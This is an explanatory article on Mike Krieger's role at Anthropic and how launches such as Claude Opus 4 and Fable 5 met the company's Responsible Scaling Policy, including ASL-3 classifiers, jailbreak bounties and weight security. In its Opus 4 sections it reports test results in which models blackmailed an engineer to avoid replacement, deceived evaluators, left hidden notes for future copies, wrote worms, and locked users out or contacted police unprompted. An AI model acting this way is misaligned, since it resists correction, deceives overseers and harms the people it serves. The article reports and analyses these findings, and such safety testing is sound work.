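# Mike Krieger on reconciling product launches with Anthropic's safety commitments

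## Who is Mike Krieger, and what did Anthropic's safety policy require before a launch?

Mike Krieger is a Brazilian software engineer who co-founded the photo-sharing app Instagram with Kevin Systrom in 2010 and was its chief technology officer until 2018. In May 2024 he became chief product officer of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, and in January 2026 he moved to Labs, its team for building experimental products. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and consumers. Its published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a set of commitments about the tests a model must go through and the protections it must have before release. While Krieger was chief product officer, his products could not launch on a new model until Anthropic had met those commitments.

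### Krieger's job at Anthropic

Krieger came to Anthropic from Artifact, a news app that used AI to recommend articles. He and Systrom launched it in January 2023, announced a year later that they would close it, and then sold it to Yahoo. Anthropic announced his appointment on 15 May 2024. According to its press release, which NBC Washington quoted, he would oversee product engineering, product management and product design. The stated aim was to expand Anthropic's business software and bring Claude to more people. Anthropic had released its first iPhone app and its first subscription plan for companies that month, after raising about $7.3 billion in a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cited Krieger's experience with "intuitive products and user experiences" as the reason for the hire, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Adds Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger as Chief Product Officer*.

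This description fits the period up to the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It may not fit the months after October 2025, when Rahul Patil joined as chief technology officer and took charge of all engineering, including product engineering.

Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* announced on 13 January 2026 that Krieger was moving to Labs to work alongside Ben Mann. Ami Vora, who had joined at the end of 2025, took over the Product organization in partnership with Patil. *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* (Hayden Field, 2026) reported that Krieger's new title was "member of technical staff", that he would report to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that he and Mann would lead Labs together. His statements about launches since then therefore come from someone who no longer runs the main product line.

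### Who held the other responsibilities

Safety testing, safeguards and security do not appear among the duties in the 2024 press release. They lay with other teams, which the company listed in Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024):

- The Frontier Red Team worked out how people might misuse a model and measured its dangerous abilities.
- Trust & Safety developed the safeguards on models in use.
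- Security and Compliance handled security safeguards and risk management.
- Alignment Science built safety measures for more capable models, tested for misaligned behavior and ran an internal program to criticize the company's own assessments.
- The RSP Team drafted the policy and coordinated the work across the company.

The Responsible Scaling Officer ranked above these teams and was a staff member whose job was to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the company designed the policy well and followed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and then chief technology officer, held the post for the first year. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024.

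Under the policy, this officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a model may be released. The policy assigns no role to a chief product officer. Anthropic does promise to ask for feedback from internal teams "with visibility into the relevant activities", which could well include product staff, but the promise covers only feedback. On paper, then, Krieger's organization built and ran the products around a model, while Amodei and Kaplan decided whether the model itself could be released. The policy doesn't show how much weight Krieger's view carried with them in practice.

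### Thresholds and tests

Anthropic issued the first RSP in September 2023 and has revised it often. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, governed the Opus 4 launch. Its only change from the previous version was to narrow the kinds of insider that the company's security had to stop. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite, so later versions are a poor guide to what applied in 2025.

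The central term in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model would become meaningfully riskier under its existing safeguards and need stronger ones. Version 2.2 had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for the automation of AI research.

| Threshold | Ability | Protections required |
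|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improving the weapons work of a moderately resourced state program | ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had not yet written |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |
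| AI R&D-5 | Speeding up AI progress so that one year brings about two years' worth at the 2018–2024 rate | At least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably a similar written case |

Cyberattacks had no threshold. Anthropic promised to keep studying the risk and to test for it before or after deployment.

CBRN-3 is the threshold that mattered most for product launches in 2025. An appendix compares what an attacker with money, up to a year of time and no specialist training could achieve with full access to the model to what the same person could have achieved with the online resources of 2023. The main table requires the model to help people create or obtain weapons "and deploy" them, but the appendix's wording is looser, since help with obtaining, producing "or deploying" them is enough. Anthropic also kept a more specific list of worrying abilities, which it treated as sensitive and did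 not publish.

Testing began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. A model met this standard if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or if it had six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A model that met neither condition needed no further tests, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could order them anyway.

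The full assessment required staff to map the likely routes to harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try hard to draw those skills out, and estimate informally how much better the model might do before the next round. Because an attacker might jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its training) or steal it, the testers had to work on versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Ideally, all this would take about a month.

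Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

### ASL-2 and ASL-3

An AI Safety Level (ASL) standard is a set of safeguards. The first version of the policy also used the term to describe models, and people still speak loosely of "an ASL-3 model", but from October 2024 it referred only to the safeguards. Each level includes both deployment and security safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what people with access to a model, including customers and Anthropic's own employees, can do with it. Security safeguards keep outsiders from stealing the model, in particular its weights, the numbers that make it work. A thief with the weights could run the model without the deployment safeguards, so neither kind can replace the other.

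ASL-2 was the baseline for every Anthropic model before Opus 4. For deployment, it required a usage policy, a published document on each significant model, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and channels for reporting dangerous outputs. For security, it required defenses that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers.

ASL-3 set a higher bar for both. For deployment, Anthropic had to show that its measures could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It needed several layers of defense, testing by experts who tried to break them, quick repair of any breach, and continuing monitoring. The company could give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, offered equivalent assurance. Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly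 increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm.

The policy's security standard required Anthropic to protect the model weights well against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic expected this to occupy roughly 5–10% of its staff. The standard did not cover state programs that specifically targeted the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable means, or insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion for insiders.

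### Sign-off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes the procedure in use. The Frontier Red Team tests the model and reports its findings in a Capability Report. A second group, Alignment Stress Testing, reviews and criticizes the report. Both documents go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide which standard the model needs.

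If the model needs ASL-3 protections, a Safeguards Report on those protections goes to the same two people. They must also have the results of a further assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. Before going ahead, they share their decision and the reports behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve the decision at this stage.

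Amodei was therefore responsible for the company's commercial results and shared the safety decision with the other signatory, a fellow co-founder. The outside checks were modest. Anthropic committed to commissioning a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its procedures, and to notifying the US government when a model needed stronger safeguards than ASL-2. Its own review of the policy's first year had found small lapses, including a set of evaluations finished three days late and some tests that might have understated a model's capabilities.

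The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could also propose changes to the policy, which the board had to approve after consulting the Trust. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this created a serious risk. Anthropic said it would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the government to regulate.

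### A worked example: biological weapons

Suppose Anthropic has trained a new model, well beyond the last one it fully assessed, and wants to know whether the model reaches CBRN-3. One of the tests in the system card is an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people. Groups of eight to ten participants have up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group has only basic internet resources, while the other also has Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte grade the plans, and the uplift is the ratio of the two groups' average scores. If the group without Claude averages 25% and the group with Claude averages 50%, the uplift is 2.

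Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. In another test, on long virology tasks, a score below 50% counts toward ruling the danger out, a score above 80% counts toward ruling it in, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. The policy sets no overall threshold, and the two signatories weigh all the results together.

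If a model is clearly below the threshold, it stays under ASL-2, and Anthropic can release it once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have accepted the Capability Report and informed the board and the Trust. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 this way in May 2025. The model's uplift was 1.70, and its scores on the two virology tasks, 0.55 and 0.635, were in the middle zone, but Anthropic concluded from the evidence as a whole that ASL-2 was enough. If a model is only just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training until the ASL-3 protections are ready.

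If the results were mixed and Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, the policy required the same steps as for a model that had reached it. Anthropic had to apply both ASL-3 standards and check that the model was far enough from CBRN-4. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in this category. According to a footnote in the policy, such uncertainty could last for a "substantial period".

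An unclear result on the CBRN-3 threshold led to the same launch conditions as a result clearly above it, so it meant as much work for anyone planning a product. The unclear result was also the more likely of the two as models improved. A result above CBRN-4 would have been far more disruptive, because Anthropic had promised to specify the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

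If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, the signatories could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's examples were blocking some responses, switching to a weaker model for certain subjects, and making the automated monitoring more sensitive. Among measures that were safe enough, the company committed to choosing the one that changed the customer's experience least, which is the closest the policy comes to a product manager's concerns. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic had to withdraw a deployed model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights.

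The approach relied heavily on judgment. Until October 2024, the policy specified evaluations in advance. Anthropic then replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold because, it said, fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and its best tests changed often. The point about tests changing often is reasonable, but the new requirement means that outsiders cannot work out from a published score what the company was obliged to do.

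### The evidence about Krieger

Most of what Krieger has said on these subjects is spoken. The long interviews include Decoder's *Anthropic's Mike Krieger wants to build AI products*, an 83-minute podcast released on 9 September 2024, four months into the job, and Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next* (66 minutes). He has also spoken at conferences, such as in Webex's *Enterprise & AI*, recorded at the Cisco AI Summit after his move to Labs. The biography on the Webex page is not fully reliable, since it still lists him as chief product officer and calls him Kevin from halfway through.

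There are few written statements from Krieger. In the May 2024 release, as PYMNTS reported, he said he believed Anthropic had "the talent, principles and technology" to help realize AI's potential, but he did not mention tests or launch decisions. His interviews are better evidence of how he understood the process than of what happened in a given launch, because he was speaking from memory, as a company executive, on topics the host had picked.

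No public document appears to record Krieger's part in any specific release decision. In its account of how it cleared Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic mentions the Frontier Red Team, Alignment Stress Testing, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust. It does not mention Krieger or the chief product officer role.

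## Why did Claude Opus 4 launch under ASL-3 protections, and how did Krieger explain it?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 weapons threshold. It had not confirmed that the model had reached it either, and in the system card it called the step a "precautionary, provisional action". Krieger talked about the purpose of the policy and some alarming behavior in tests, on stage at the launch and eight days later on the podcast Hard Fork. The reasons for choosing ASL-3 come from Anthropic's documents, a spokesperson and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

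### Deciding before the tests ended

The decision goes back to the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 under ASL-2. Testers had seen some improvement on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. After that launch, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put stronger protections on its next top model whether or not tests had shown they were needed. It wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it wanted to start early because it expected the first version to need a lot of fixing.

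The tests on Opus 4 were then inconclusive. The model clearly beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, and several outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic also found that the model did better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts. Abilities varied between snapshots, the versions of a model saved at different points in training, so the company included every snapshot's scores in its report to the decision-makers. Kaplan and Dario Amodei chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 and kept ASL-2 for Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less.

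Kaplan explained the choice most plainly to TIME. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but the company thought it was close enough that it could not rule out the danger (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

Preparing early also protects a launch date. Anthropic noted that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer testers need to determine whether it has crossed it. Without the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to wait for the tests and hope for a low result, find equally good interim measures, or hold the model back. With the protections in place, it only had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Customers could use the model before the remaining tests were finished, and those tests affected only whether Anthropic could later remove the protections. Earlier in May, Kaplan told TIME,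 "We really don't want to impact customers," according to Perrigo.

A spokesperson told Fortune much the same on launch day. She said the company had expected it might take this step when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had "proactively decided" on ASL-3 in the run-up to Opus 4. Goldman and Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* that Anthropic did not say what had triggered the decision. The spokesperson's wording matches the company's announcement almost sentence for sentence, so her account doesn't independently confirm it.

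"Proactively" describes how Anthropic built the protections better than how it used them at launch. Anthropic chose to build them early, but after the unclear results on Opus 4, its policy required it to use them. In the announcement, Anthropic first explained this requirement and then described ASL-3 as a cautious choice that the policy "allows".

### The protections

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into three groups (prohibited, clearly permissible, and relevant to the threat but possibly permissible) and generated artificial examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. When Anthropic reran its biology-related test requests with the new safeguards on, the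 safeguards blocked every harmful answer, which raised the share of harmless responses across all its clearly forbidden test requests from 98.43% to 98.76%.

Anthropic focused the classifiers on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past all the safeguards and let an attacker extract long chains of instructions. It chose this focus because biosecurity experts had said that an AI model would add to the danger mostly by helping with long processes over many exchanges. Anthropic did not try to stop every one-off jailbreak, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

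Anthropic also paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. It ran this bug bounty before launch with the security firm HackerOne, first testing the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then on Opus 4. Perrigo reported that the program had found one universal jailbreak by launch day. Anthropic fixed it, and the person who found it received $25,000. The company also reviewed traffic afterward and worked with firms that searched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers against a new attack within days or weeks.

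Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, many of them standard practice elsewhere. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. A less common measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had predicted. According to Perrigo, the company still judged itself vulnerable to attacks by states.

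### Krieger at the launch event

Anthropic released the models at Code with Claude, its first developer conference, in San Francisco. Krieger opened the event and Amodei announced the models. Krieger told the audience that one of the goals for Claude 4 had been "powerful AI that safely introduces new model capabilities", according to a transcript of Anthropic's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*. Later, while interviewing Amodei on stage, he said the idea of safety and capability advancing together had inspired him and was one of his reasons for joining Anthropic.

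The rest of Krieger's remarks were mostly about coding, AI agents and tools for developers. He doesn't mention ASL-3 in the transcript, which has a gap in the middle of his talk, and none of his recorded questions to Amodei was about it. This was a sales event for programmers, so the omission is not surprising.

### Krieger on the purpose of the policy

On 30 May, in Hard Fork's *The A.I. Jobpocalypse + Building at Anthropic with Mike Krieger* (2025), hosts Kevin Roose of The New York Times and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer asked Krieger what the unintended harms of social media had taught him. (Newton disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic.) Krieger answered that Instagram's problems had come with scale. When ten people use a photo app, its makers only want to know whether anyone likes it. Bullying and damage to teenagers' body image arise between users, and he thought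 they would hardly come up for someone who used the app as a private diary.

Krieger said AI was different because a biological threat did not require a billion people to use it for something harmful. "It could just be one person," he said, and that was why Anthropic had the RSP. Kaplan had made a similar point to TIME, contrasting terrorist attacks that kill ten or a hundred people with a pandemic that killed millions.

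This is a good explanation of why the tests come before a release. A social network can add moderation as harms appear, but an AI company would be acting too late if it waited for evidence of a biological attack. The explanation fits CBRN-3 well, but it leaves out the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, where the danger does not depend on a lone attacker.

Later in the interview, while discussing young people who grow attached to chatbots, Krieger called the policy "a living document" that Anthropic had revised and added to. He suggested that excessive friendliness and users' over-reliance on AI were also risks to think about, and said the policy already included manipulation. That was imprecise at best, because none of the policy's thresholds covered manipulation. Krieger seems to have confused the policy with a separate assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it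 behaves as its developers intend, in which Anthropic tested Opus 4 for deception and attempts to manipulate users.

### The blackmail test

The finding that drew the most attention came from the alignment assessment, the first that Anthropic had published in such detail with a model. In one group of scenarios, Anthropic told Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

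Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also used blackmail, but less often.

The testers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic concluded that extreme actions like blackmail were rare and hard to provoke in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models. The 84% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

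When Hard Fork's hosts asked what had happened, Krieger said that "these are bugs rather than features" and called the scenario very contrived. He explained that Anthropic runs such tests to see what the model does and then choose a remedy, which could be further training, classifiers to prevent the behavior, or withholding the tools the model would need. A host then recounted the details of the emails and the affair and asked whether he had them right. Krieger replied, "I think that sounds right," which may mean he did not know the test closely.

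The model that customers received still attempted blackmail under the test conditions. Anthropic's system card gives results for the released model unless it specifies otherwise, and it attributes the 84% figure to Claude Opus 4 without qualification. "Bug" is a fair word for the behavior because nobody at Anthropic wanted it, but it can also suggest a fault that engineers fixed before release, particularly as the host had placed the blackmail in "early testing" and Krieger did not correct this.

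Krieger was more cautious about other companies' models. "We don't know," he said, though he suspected they would show similar patterns and wanted to see the experiment run. Anthropic later ran one itself, and the results largely supported his suspicion. In its simulation, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80% each, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Anthropic tested 16 models, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, and models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

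Anthropic designed the test and had an interest in finding that the problem was general. Even so, the gap between Opus 4 and Gemini was tiny, so it is hard to blame something peculiar to Claude. The 96% rate is not directly comparable with the 84% in the system card because the scenarios differed. Anthropic (2026) was still studying failures of this kind in the summer of 2026, in newer models from six developers.

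The hosts also asked how anyone could build products on a model that its makers did not fully understand. Krieger described an early prototype for Amazon's Alexa+ assistant in which a broken tool kept Claude from setting an alarm, so it set a 36-hour timer instead. He saw the design problem as allowing this kind of initiative while preventing actions the user did not want. The system card describes a more serious form of the same trait. When testers gave Opus 4 access to a command line, told it to "take initiative" and showed it serious wrongdoing by its users, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking people out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic advised customers to be careful with such instructions.

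### Objections to the launch

On launch day, freelance journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of dropping a promise in its first policy, from 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had now released a model under ASL-3 protections without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close, and that the new policy didn't set out any in as much detail.

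Lovely is right that the commitment shrank. By March 2025, Anthropic had defined the abilities that would require more than ASL-3, so it could rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards it had not yet written, but it no longer promised the rest of the commitment. One reader of the post asked whether the company had technically broken its word, since it had never determined that Opus 4 passed the threshold. That defense is technically valid, but accepting it would reward a company for leaving its tests unfinished.

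Lovely also complained that Anthropic had made the change quietly. The main version history did not flag it, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did discuss it. Anthropic denied that it could update the policy at any time, citing its procedure, which requires the board to approve changes.

A separate objection concerns the policy revision of 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the revision minor. It looks larger because Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders as those who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the model,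 although the rule requiring a second person's approval still applied to them.

In the comments under the post on Obsolete, Lovely called this "a more significant walkback" than the missing definition of ASL-4. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic lowered the standard because it could not otherwise have met it by launch day. This is unproven, since Anthropic's version log gives no reason for the change.

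Apollo Research, an outside group Anthropic hired to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It still advised against deploying that version, even inside the company.

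Anthropic published this advice in the system card and agreed that the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "highly concerning". It blamed most of the problem on the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it largely corrected through further training, partly by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out. It also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic believed that the final model behaved roughly like others already on the market, but it based this on its own similar scenarios and had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. A commenter on Lovely's post found it strange that the company had not hired Apollo again to check.

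Jan Leike and Amodei, rather than Krieger, answered when reporters raised the deception and blackmail findings at the launch event. "I think we ended up in a really good spot," said Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). He added that such behavior showed why the testing was needed. Amodei said that once models could threaten humanity, testing would not be enough and developers would also have to understand how the models worked. He said current models had not reached that point.

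On Hard Fork, Krieger did not discuss the ASL-4 promise, the change to the security standard or Apollo's advice, and the hosts did not ask about them. He said Anthropic had added to the policy, but did not mention that its latest revision, sixteen days earlier, had narrowed it.

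## How does safety review change when a product ships and what it looks like?

The safety work that Krieger and Anthropic have described in public took from part of a day to several months, and only some of it clearly came from the RSP. Krieger gave his fullest account in September 2024, when he told Decoder about a novelty version of Claude that went out within 24 hours and a sharing feature that launched a week and a half late. The longest delay came after he had left his job as chief product officer. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld from general use the first of its Mythos-class models, which are more powerful than its Opus models. It released a public version in June, with safeguards that pass some requests to an older model.

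Krieger described himself to Decoder as "a ship-oriented person". In Instagram's early days, he said, some decisions to release a week earlier with fewer features had been "existential to the company". He felt the same urgency about new models at Anthropic: "Let's get it out. I want to see people use it." But when the team drew up a timeline, it had to allow time between finishing a model and releasing it for the work needed to comply with the RSP. He said the product and research teams saw this work as "why this company exists" rather than as an obstacle.

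Krieger didn't say how many days the work took. Under the 2025 policy, a full assessment would ideally take about a month. Time scheduled from the start doesn't feel like a delay to the team, and outsiders see only the release date. The waits Krieger described in detail were of a different kind.

### Golden Gate Claude and shared Artifacts

In Krieger's second week, Anthropic's researchers published a paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They had found a feature in Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, Claude answered as though it were the bridge. Someone asked on the company's Slack whether they should release this version. About 24 hours later, Golden Gate Claude was on the website, where it stayed for roughly two days.

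In those 24 hours, staff did some product engineering, adjusted the model and ran "a whole battery of safety evals", Krieger told Decoder. They also considered new harms this version might cause. People associate the bridge with suicides, so the team wanted to be sure the model would not guide anyone toward suicide. Krieger said the tests could be quick because the model was a variant of an existing one, and that a new model would need longer.

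He was impressed that nobody asked whether to run the tests. This is some evidence of the company's habits, but Golden Gate Claude was a joke with no revenue or announced launch date, so the company had little to lose by testing it. He didn't say whether any of the tests were RSP evaluations. The suicide check was an ordinary product safety test, outside the RSP's thresholds.

In the second case, the team delayed a launch by a week and a half. Artifacts are documents, small apps and other work that Claude produces for a user, and Anthropic wanted to let people publish them on the web. Krieger had spent almost ten years dealing with shared content at Instagram and recognized the problems this raised, such as whether people had usernames and how anyone would report a bad Artifact. During the delay, the team worked out reporting, moderation and takedown, limits on distribution, and how the rules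 should differ between individual and team accounts.

This had nothing to do with the RSP. Any company that lets the public post on the web needs such tools, and Krieger called it "a very common problem in shared content". The story is good evidence that he would hold back a feature for trust and safety reasons, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's unusual policy, because a careful social media company would have done the same.

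### The wait for a public Mythos model

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, only to a group of security teams and providers of critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer models of this level to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners. It suspended both models later that month and then restored them.

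Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Fortune that the timing of the public release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months.

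Krieger's recollections suggest that staff had been using such models for somewhat longer. In Every's *How Anthropic Uses Claude Fable 5 With Mike Krieger*, an interview recorded the day before the launch, he said the first one became available internally a month and a half or two months after he moved to Labs, which would be around the beginning of March. He also described a colleague in sales and marketing who had spent a couple of months building tools with a model like Fable. Anthropic's staff therefore had use of these models about three months before the public did.

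This delay looks like a judgment Anthropic made separately from the RSP, about a serious risk that was larger than a moderation problem but outside the thresholds that governed Opus 4. The 2025 version of the RSP had no threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the launch announcement, Anthropic justified the restriction by the danger of misuse and did not cite the RSP.

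Limited computing capacity may also have contributed to the restricted release in April, though Anthropic has not given this as a reason. A model that is expensive to run is easier to hold back than one a company could sell to everyone at once. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, and even in June Anthropic planned to include Fable in subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra, because it expected very high demand.

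### Layers of protection

When Decoder's host asked where moderation sat in the company, Krieger named three places. The first is training, where Anthropic uses a written constitution to teach Claude how to behave, including what it should be willing to answer. Krieger said this was closely linked to responsible scaling. The second is the system prompt, the instructions the company gives the model before a user types anything. The third is the trust and safety team, which handles "last-mile remediation" by moderating what people publish and catching copyrighted text or other harmful answers that training and the system prompt didn't prevent.

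Krieger said Anthropic's head of trust and safety called this the Swiss cheese method, because every layer has holes but several together should stop most things. That works only if the layers have holes in different places. A trick that gets the model to ignore its training may also get it to ignore its system prompt, since both depend on the same model. Classifiers like those on Opus 4 help because they don't depend on Claude's own judgment.

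Product staff work on at least two of the layers. In the 2025 Lenny's Podcast episode *Mike Krieger*, Krieger said "we have the ultimate prompting job", referring to writing the system prompt for Claude's website. He also said that product managers now joined researchers in post-training, the later stage of training that gives a model particular skills and habits, instead of waiting for a finished model. This lets them hear about safety problems early. It also means that both commercial goals and safety requirements influence training, where outsiders can't easily see which prevailed.

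By 2026, Krieger was wary of relying on prompts to fix faults. In Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, he compared adding instructions in capital letters to telling a flaky computer system to try again in five seconds. He said a new employee given a hundred rules on the first day will remember the last one. He preferred to redesign the tools or split the work between two agents, each with less to keep track of. He was talking about reliability in general, but the argument applies equally to safety instructions.

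Agents, which act on a user's behalf, make the design harder. On Hard Fork, Krieger gave an example of creativity in which a customer asked Claude for a spoken version of a text. Claude couldn't produce speech, so it found a free web tool, pasted the text in and recorded the result. In a business, doing the same thing could send a confidential document to an unknown website.

Krieger returned to the problem in the 2026 interview with Every, while discussing OpenClaw, an agent that gives a model wide access to a person's tools and accounts. He said most products make the user approve such access "for good reasons", but he wanted something between those products and a "YOLO product". He thought a company could either allow the agent to do nearly everything and surround it with safeguards, or find a boundary that left it useful but unlikely to email all the user's contacts. He did not say which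 approach Anthropic would choose.

### Engagement and flattery

A chatbot can also do harm by telling users what they want to hear. Developers can encourage this habit, called sycophancy, by training a model on users' approval. The commercial temptation to please users is familiar from social media, where companies track how long people stay and how often they come back. Krieger, who knew those measures well, guessed on Decoder that people spent far more time on TikTok than they ever had on Instagram. He joked that building advanced AI so that everyone could spend time on TikTok "would not be my preferred future outcome".

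His remarks about his news app, Artifact, are more concrete. He told Lenny's Podcast that he and Kevin Systrom had refused to use some tactics that helped other news apps spread, such as putting an extra page between a shared link and the article. He conceded that Artifact might have grown more with them. He accepted a commercial cost here, but the company was already struggling, and the choice was as much about taste as harm.

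At Anthropic, Krieger wanted Claude to disagree with him. He told Lenny's Podcast that he used it to criticize his product strategy and that for most of a year its comments had been bland. Asking what could be better produced little, so he started telling it to "roast" the document. Even then, he said, Claude was "a pretty nice entity" and hard to make brutal. Opus 4 was the first model to give him an angle he had not considered. A year later, speaking to Every, he praised Fable for sometimes rejecting a code reviewer's comment instead of agreeing at once.

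These are one satisfied user's impressions, and they concern work where an agreeable answer is useless. Flattery is a greater risk when someone brings Claude a personal problem, because no test will fail if the advice is bad. User feedback reaches the researchers, and Krieger told Decoder that this kept them out of an ivory tower. He gave the example of start-ups reporting which coding tasks Claude did badly. Complaints that code doesn't run are a safer guide for training than reports that users enjoyed a conversation.

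### How Fable 5 handles dangerous requests

Fable 5 is the clearest example of how safety can change a product. Classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The design depends on Opus 4.8, an older model, being too weak to do serious damage. Axios reported that it lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

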